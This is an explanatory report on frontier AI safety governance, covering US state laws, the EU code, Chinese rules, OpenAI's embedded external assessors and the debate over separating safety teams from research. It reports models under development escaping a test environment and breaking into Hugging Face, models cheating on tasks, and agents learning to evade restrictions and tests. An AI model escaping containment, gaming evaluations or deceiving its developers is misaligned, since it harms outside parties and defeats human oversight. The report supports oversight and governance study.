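Even the break-in at Hugging Face may not have been a reportable incident. Three of the law's four definitions require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's models were being tested on hacking, not deception, so the fourth definition might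 apply if they deceived OpenAI rather than simply finding a way out that nobody was watching.

The law may help outsiders more by protecting employees who report problems. It covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, which describes a preparedness team quite well. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with authority over them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that protected activity contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

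### New York and Illinois

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* treats New York's RAISE Act as the natural comparison for California's law. The final RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York has already opened registration for these developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, so New York may learn of an incident while the company is still investigating it.

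Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own procedure for approving a release, which outsiders can't tell from a published framework. But the audits don't start until 2028, so state law won't require anyone to verify the companies' accounts for at least another year.

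### The European code

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act by following its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance in another way.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level or of learning that it will. Under the code's safety and security chapter, the developer writes a framework, assesses each model and reports on it to the Commission's AI Office. The developer also sends an initial report of any serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has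 been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

As in California, the regulator gets more information than the public. OpenAI calls its Frontier Governance Framework a "publicly available summary" of the safety framework it maintains for Europe. OpenAI also promises to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

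The code covers a company's internal organisation in more detail than the California law does. Signatories must define who oversees severe risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that it is adequate. They can comply by adopting an arrangement set out in the code, under which the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also be responsible for research or product development. At OpenAI, neither Mia Glaese nor her manager, Mark Chen, would qualify for that role, because both have research duties. OpenAI could give the role to another executive or, since the code allows alternatives, argue that a different structure works equally well. OpenAI's public document doesn't name an executive for the role.

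The code also requires management to make sure the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. It doesn't require the company to publish the amounts, so it would be little help to an outsider comparing the budgets of Seed's department and OpenAI's Preparedness team.

### Does any of this cover ByteDance?

ByteDance's revenue is well above the thresholds in the California and New York laws. California's definitions don't depend on where a company has its headquarters, and Seed is recruiting in San Jose. It's unclear whether ByteDance meets the computing-power thresholds, because it doesn't appear to have published how much computing power it used to train its latest models.

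A common rule of thumb gives an idea of the scale. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token of text. For a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and learns from 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations

Such a model would be at three times the EU's compute threshold but less than a third of California's. Many recent models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, which reduces training compute, so a developer can get close to the frontier and stay below 10²⁶ operations. Heavy reinforcement learning increases training compute again.

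If ByteDance has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train any Seed model, or has started training one that it intends to take that far, it looks like a large frontier developer under the text of California's SB 53. Its lack of a published framework would then be a possible violation as well as a gap in its disclosures. A court might still have to decide how far California can regulate a model trained abroad. New York's and Illinois's laws raise similar questions.

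The EU AI Act's threshold is lower, but it applies only if ByteDance offers the model in the EU. Doubao is mainly a Chinese product, so whether the Act applies depends on what ByteDance sells to European customers through its cloud business and coding tools. TikTok's presence in Europe doesn't by itself bring Seed's models under the Act.

### China's rules

ByteDance falls under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services because it offers Doubao to the public in China. These binding rules forbid content such as incitement to subvert the state, and they set requirements for training data and personal information. A service that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities.

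The measures mostly cover the content a model generates for the public. They exclude research and development that hasn't led to a public service, so they wouldn't cover a research model escaping from a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July. Other Chinese laws would cover the resulting break-in but wouldn't require the developer to have tested the model's hacking ability first.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, comes closer to preparedness because it covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But it is guidance and carries no penalties. A company can cite it without saying how capable a model would have to be before the company held it back.

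In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies also signed voluntary safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, an industry body. Their promises include setting up safety teams and attacking their own models to find weaknesses. A signature from ByteDance would matter less than a published threshold, and it is unconfirmed whether the company signed. Caijing didn't mention the commitments in its account of Seed's email.

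### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside testers used to examine models mainly shortly before release, without access to their internal workings. OpenAI has given these testers early versions of its models since GPT‑4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT‑5, it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception, long-range autonomy and the ability to plan laboratory work.

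The terms were often restrictive. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT‑5.6 Sol in June, it had access to both the finished model and a version without its usual guardrails, as well as the model's written reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. The post still reported that METR had caught the model cheating on its software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

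A month later, models that OpenAI was still developing broke into Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that no test of a finished model could have caught this. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly pursue their own aims, argued that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Evaluators can check these procedures only from inside the company.

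Anthropic promised to let evaluators in, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, which is normal for security flaws but less obviously necessary for a finding that a company ignored its own rules.

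On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and the assessors' posts describe the terms.

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports.
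- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of the monitors themselves, has only preliminary agreement.
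- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests pick up behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check than the other three.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about the conditions of outside access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the embedded staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI may also ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the redactions affected its conclusions, and the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee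 will receive the unredacted version.

Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The case for embedded evaluators rests largely on these models, and Transluce will have access to at least one. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was evading OpenAI's tests, the board's committee would learn of it but the public would not.

Apollo's main difficulty is with what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees, which it can't publish unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own limits essential to the pilot.

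According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must also inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. That would discourage most employees with something awkward to report. California's whistleblower law might not protect them, since it doesn't list outside assessors as recipients of reports.

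Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Nightingale researchers said the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

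The pilots are still an advance on June. OpenAI has given up the right to approve the text of these reports, at least for Apollo and Transluce, and Apollo's agreement forbids redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But the pilots fall well short of what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, whereas Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks.

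The assessments also cover only part of a preparedness team's work. None of the published assignments is to check whether OpenAI properly tests its models for biological weapons risks, or to find out who overruled whom in a launch decision.

### Seed's promise of outside testing

In October Seed promised to cooperate with outside evaluators, but by early December it doesn't seem to have named one or published a result. Eight weeks is a short time to negotiate access, so this isn't yet evidence of bad faith. OpenAI took about nine weeks after Altman's promise to sign four agreements, even though it had worked with several of the organisations before.

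The OpenAI agreements show what Seed would have to disclose for its promise of independent testing to mean much. Outsiders know how many people Apollo is sending, for how long, which questions they will try to answer, and what OpenAI can remove from Apollo's reports. They know nothing comparable about Seed, which could let a university run a standard set of harmful questions on a finished model and truthfully call that independent testing.

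### What safety scores can show

Outsiders can also test a company's products without its cooperation. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measured how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
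| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to matter to anyone choosing an agent, but they are a poor guide to the companies' safety departments. Google, under a single safety framework, produced one model that cheated in 8% of runs and another that cheated in nearly 63%. Model size, type of training and intended use probably explain much of that gap.

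OpenAI's record is just as hard to interpret. An OpenAI model had the highest cheating rate METR detected in June, while a different OpenAI model had the lowest rate Gray Swan found in December. The tests differ, and METR warned that an evaluation's prompts can change how often a model cheats. If OpenAI's models did improve, the July reorganisation may not be the reason, since OpenAI also changed its training and monitoring after the break-in.

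Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, runs a monitoring platform that tests Chinese and Western models on hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It scores a model's dangerous abilities separately from its safeguards. A weak model that answers every harmful request may pose less danger than a strong one that refuses most of them, and a single safety score would hide this. Such scores for Seed's latest models would be more useful than the capability results in ByteDance's model cards, but they wouldn't show whether Yan Lin's staff had found the same problems first or whether anyone had acted on their findings.

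The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI each a D. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and DeepSeek, failed. ByteDance was not among the seven companies graded.

An index can cover frameworks and governance, which a test of a model can't, but some of its evidence comes from the companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), for example, OpenAI listed the organisations that had tested its o3 model, including METR, Apollo and the American and British government institutes. That answer is useful and mostly checkable, since some of the testers publish. It gives less information about whether the tests affected the launch. An index that relies on disclosure also can't easily distinguish a company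 that does little safety work from one that publishes little about it, which is a particular problem for a Chinese developer with few public documents.

Some of a preparedness team's most important work never produces a score. OpenAI shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra after its own alignment tests, so customers never got the model and a public tracker couldn't rank it. If a company had released the same model, outsiders would have had more data, but the company's safety record would have been worse.

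## Whether a safety team should be separate from research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under its research leaders, and it now has different leads for different preparedness subjects. Three months later Seed created a single department. The companies seem to have gone in opposite directions, but Seed also put Yan Lin's department under its head of research and development. "Separate" can mean several things:

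- Separate staff: the safety people have their own team and their own head. Seed has this. OpenAI says its Preparedness team still exists, but the team apparently has no full-time head.
- A separate reporting line: the head answers to somebody who isn't responsible for building models. Neither company has this.
- Separate power to decide: safety staff can hold back a release that research leaders want. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend, and Seed hasn't disclosed what Yan's department can do.

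A company can have one of these without the others. Anthropic, for example, spreads its safety work across several teams, but its Responsible Scaling Officer decides on releases together with the chief executive.

### The case for putting safety inside research

OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, wanted safety staff to influence a model from the start. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) contrasts this with a final checkpoint before launch. By then, the company has paid for the training and may have promised customers a date. A tester who follows the training week by week can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix.

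But a safety team doesn't have to share a boss with the researchers to get access to their information. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that internal auditors report to the board and should have unrestricted access to a company's information. Safety testers could have the same right, but it would help them less than it seems, because they would have to know what to ask for. People who attend the developers' meetings also hear about problems that nobody thought to report.

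Some problems are also hard to fix after training. When an agent has learned to get round restrictions through reinforcement learning, the researchers who run the training have to change the scoring. But the people who design a fix want it to have worked, and may train the model on examples too close to the test. If the model then passes, nobody knows whether the training removed the behaviour or only its most recognisable form.

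Another argument for integration is access to computing power. A team inside research can use the same machines and tools as the model builders, whereas a separate team depends on the company's promises to provide them. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team in 2023, then dissolved the team the next year. Supporters of independence could answer that the board should control the safety budget, so that research leaders can't take computing power away from the safety team before a launch.

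Integration should also reduce delay, since there are fewer handovers. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) accepts that independent checks slow a company down, but thinks some delay is worthwhile. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT‑4, and he suggests that auditors might have found flaws in its methods and added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can be in a company's own interest, because Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But those mistakes embarrassed Google itself, and investors would have less reason to punish a launch that slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe for everybody else.

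### The case for keeping it apart

The main argument for independence is that pressure to ship can bias safety evaluations. Schuett points out that the people who build a model often run its evaluations during training, and that they may play down a worrying result, consciously or not. A pause is expensive for the company, so everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Testers are freer to disagree if their promotions don't depend on the people building the model.

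Separating the teams on an organisation chart doesn't remove this pressure, though. Senior managers find informal ways to influence even internal auditors, and any employee with shares gains from a successful launch. Separation can also leave testers uninformed. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, reports a complaint from other industries that risk staff may not realise they see only what the business side chooses to show them.

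Constantin worried that no single team at OpenAI had the whole picture. Suppose, for example, that the biology lead approves a model because identity checks will restrict its most dangerous help to approved scientists, while the cybersecurity lead finds that the model is very good at getting round identity checks. Each report might look acceptable alone, but together they show that the biology safeguard may fail. A team that handled both subjects would be more likely to notice. OpenAI could reply that its Safety Advisory Group sees the reports on every subject, and that specialists notice more within their own fields. This works if somebody in the group has time to look for such interactions.

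Having one person answer for the result also helps. Schuett quotes a common warning about divided responsibility: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". But a head of preparedness without authority may just be a scapegoat. There is a case for holding the head of research responsible instead, since that person can change the model.

### Three lines of defence

The three lines of defence model, which spread through banking after the 2007–08 financial crisis, combines integration and independence by giving different people different jobs. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett applies it to AI companies as follows.

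- The first line consists of the managers who build and sell the product. They are responsible for its risks, from the lead of a single research project up to the executive in charge of research.
- The second line consists of risk, legal and compliance staff, who help the builders but also monitor and challenge them. They are still part of management.
- The third line is internal audit, a team outside management that reports to the board and checks whether everyone else is doing their job.

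Schuett advised companies not to give second-line duties to their technical safety or ethics teams, because those teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. He wrote this before OpenAI had a Preparedness team, whose job is to manage risk, so the advice now fits alignment researchers better than preparedness staff.

Take a release decision about a model that may be able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Under this arrangement, the company would proceed roughly like this:

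1. The research team tests the model during training and builds a filter against dangerous requests. The head of research tells the chief executive that the remaining risk is acceptable, and is responsible for that claim.
2. Preparedness staff challenge the claim. They write their own test questions, keep these secret from the builders, and try to get past the filter. Their head reports the result to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee.
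3. The chief executive decides. The model doesn't give the preparedness staff a veto, so a company that wants them to have one must add it.
4. Internal auditors examine how the company reached its decision. They check whether staff ran every test that the safety framework requires, and whether anybody moved the pass mark after seeing the score. They can attend meetings, interview staff and read documents.
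5. The board hears from the head of preparedness how dangerous the model is, and from the chief auditor how far to trust that assessment. The directors can press for more tests or, in an extreme case, replace the chief executive.

The auditors don't need to repeat the biology work. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance, which includes release gates and the power to override them. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around the safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year would miss about three launches. They suggest auditing different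 things at different intervals, and combining a chief auditor inside the company with outside specialists.

When Schuett wrote his article on internal audit, no frontier developer seemed to have such a function. Alphabet and Microsoft had general audit teams, but he thought that such teams at big technology companies often neglected the dangers of AI to society. This may change, because internal auditors could do the checking that the EU's code of practice requires, and because OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public and internal audit is standard at listed companies. However, internal audit has traditionally concentrated on finance, and few people know both auditing and AI, so a company could easily hire excellent auditors who can't tell a good test for biological risk from a bad one.

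There is little evidence that any of this works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. Some research covers internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 chief auditors at German multinationals. It found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit, but it was small and measured only perceptions. Critics of the model also say that risk staff are often too close to the people making money, or lack the expertise to challenge them.

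### Evidence from banks

The best numbers come from a study of how much standing US banks gave their risk managers. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index from six facts about each bank:

- whether it had a chief risk officer;
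- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

They combined these into one score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that sets the weights from the data. They then compared the score with each bank's "tail risk", which they defined as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year. Tail risk across the whole sample was 4.7%.

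Banks with stronger risk management before the crisis did better in 2007 and 2008, when an increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 10.64% lower tail risk. From 1995 to 2010, the same increase was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk in comparisons between banks and 13.2% in comparisons of each bank with itself over time. Those reductions would lower the average loss on a very bad day from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, which is useful but not enough for a bank to rely on alone.

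It is difficult to show that the risk managers caused the lower risk, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more power. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation: after the 1998 Russian financial crisis, the banks with the worst losses did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks did. Comparing the same bank over time removes the effect of a stable culture, but a bank may also become more cautious and promote its risk officer at the same time. Their further tests suggest that this can't explain the whole result. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a review of the research, also warns that causation is hard to establish, and that a bank's wider governance seems to determine how strong its risk function is.

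Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, so the job title can't explain why some banks fared better than others in the crisis. In 2009, fewer than half of the banks had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives. By analogy, Seed's creation of a department is weak evidence about safety until outsiders know its head's rank and influence. At OpenAI, Saachi Jain has two research managers above her, and a bank with a similar arrangement would probably have scored low on this index.

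The size of the effect at banks can't be assumed to hold at AI companies. Bank risk managers have decades of data on losses, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. The tail risk in the study is also a risk of losses to the bank's own shareholders. They therefore have more reason to give a risk officer real power than the owners of an AI company, whose worst accidents would mostly hurt outsiders.

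### Evidence from NASA

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, after a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident as much to NASA's culture and structure as to the foam.

Congress required NASA to have safety offices after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but their funding was tied to the programmes they oversaw. After the *Challenger* accident in 1986, a commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created an office at its headquarters, but its head didn't get that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on other programmes for money. Government auditors objected to this arrangement in 1990, but NASA never centralised the funding. In 2002 a task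 force reported that NASA still had no truly independent safety function that could halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed giving such a function one of "three keys" needed to approve a flight, so that it could stop any launch.

The accident board did not think the third key was a perfect solution, but it agreed that an independent body needed the power to stop preparations for a flight. According to the summary reproduced by Spaceflight Now, it also wanted an independent technical authority with complete control over requirements and any waivers to them. Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte explaining why: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

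This is a case study of one agency, by investigators who knew the outcome. Its conclusions aren't only hindsight, though, because reviews in 1990, 1999 and 2002 had criticised the same lack of independence before *Columbia* was lost. The case also shows that an independent team is not much use if it can't reach the people making the decision. The engineers who assessed the foam strike during the flight had the right expertise, but their instructions were vague and they had little direct connection to the mission's managers. The board considered this the main reason communication about the damage was so poor.

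An AI company could copy NASA's technical authority by putting its capability thresholds, and any exceptions to them, under somebody with no stake in the launch. At OpenAI, the executive who decides on releases can also approve changes to the framework. The NASA model carries over less well in other ways, because NASA had detailed engineering requirements to enforce, while AI companies are still working theirs out. A shuttle also stays on the launch pad until somebody approves the flight, whereas an AI model can do damage during development, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, so the authority would have to cover training and internal use too.

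The bank and NASA cases both suggest that safety staff's rank, money and power to refuse an exception matter more than their place in the organization, though neither case provides much evidence about which place is best. A sensible company could keep most of its safety researchers close to the model builders and still have a smaller group with its own budget, its own tests and direct access to the board.

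### Alignment and preparedness in one department

Seed has good reasons to keep alignment and preparedness together. When an agent does something dangerous, a joint team can check for both misuse and faulty training. Testers also need to know both what a model can do and how it tends to behave, because a model that is good at hacking but reliably respects its permissions is less dangerous than an equally skilled one that doesn't. And a new department may not have enough people to split.

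The greatest risk is that the department, which both builds safeguards and evaluates models, will judge its own work. Suppose Yan's researchers train a model to refuse questions about pathogens and then test it. They will naturally try the tricks they thought of during training. A 99% refusal rate would show that the model handles those tricks, but an attacker may use one they never considered. In terms of the three lines, Seed has put some of the builders on the same team as the people who should challenge them.

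Under a joint budget, work on rare catastrophes will be easier to cut than work on reliable agents, which customers ask for, if Yan has to drop one project before a launch.

Splitting the department wouldn't necessarily remove the blind spot. Testers in a separate team may have read the same papers and have the same ideas, and the people who built a safeguard often know best where it is weak. Anthropic set up a team that, although part of the company, has the job of demonstrating how Anthropic's own alignment methods could fail. Schuett mentions this team as a possible model for auditors.

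Seed could do something similar without breaking up the department. Yan could assign some staff to testing, with no role in training, and keep some of the tests hidden from the trainers. The testers' report should also go, unedited, to somebody outside Seed. Because Liang Rubo runs both Seed and ByteDance, that would have to be the company's board or an outside evaluator.
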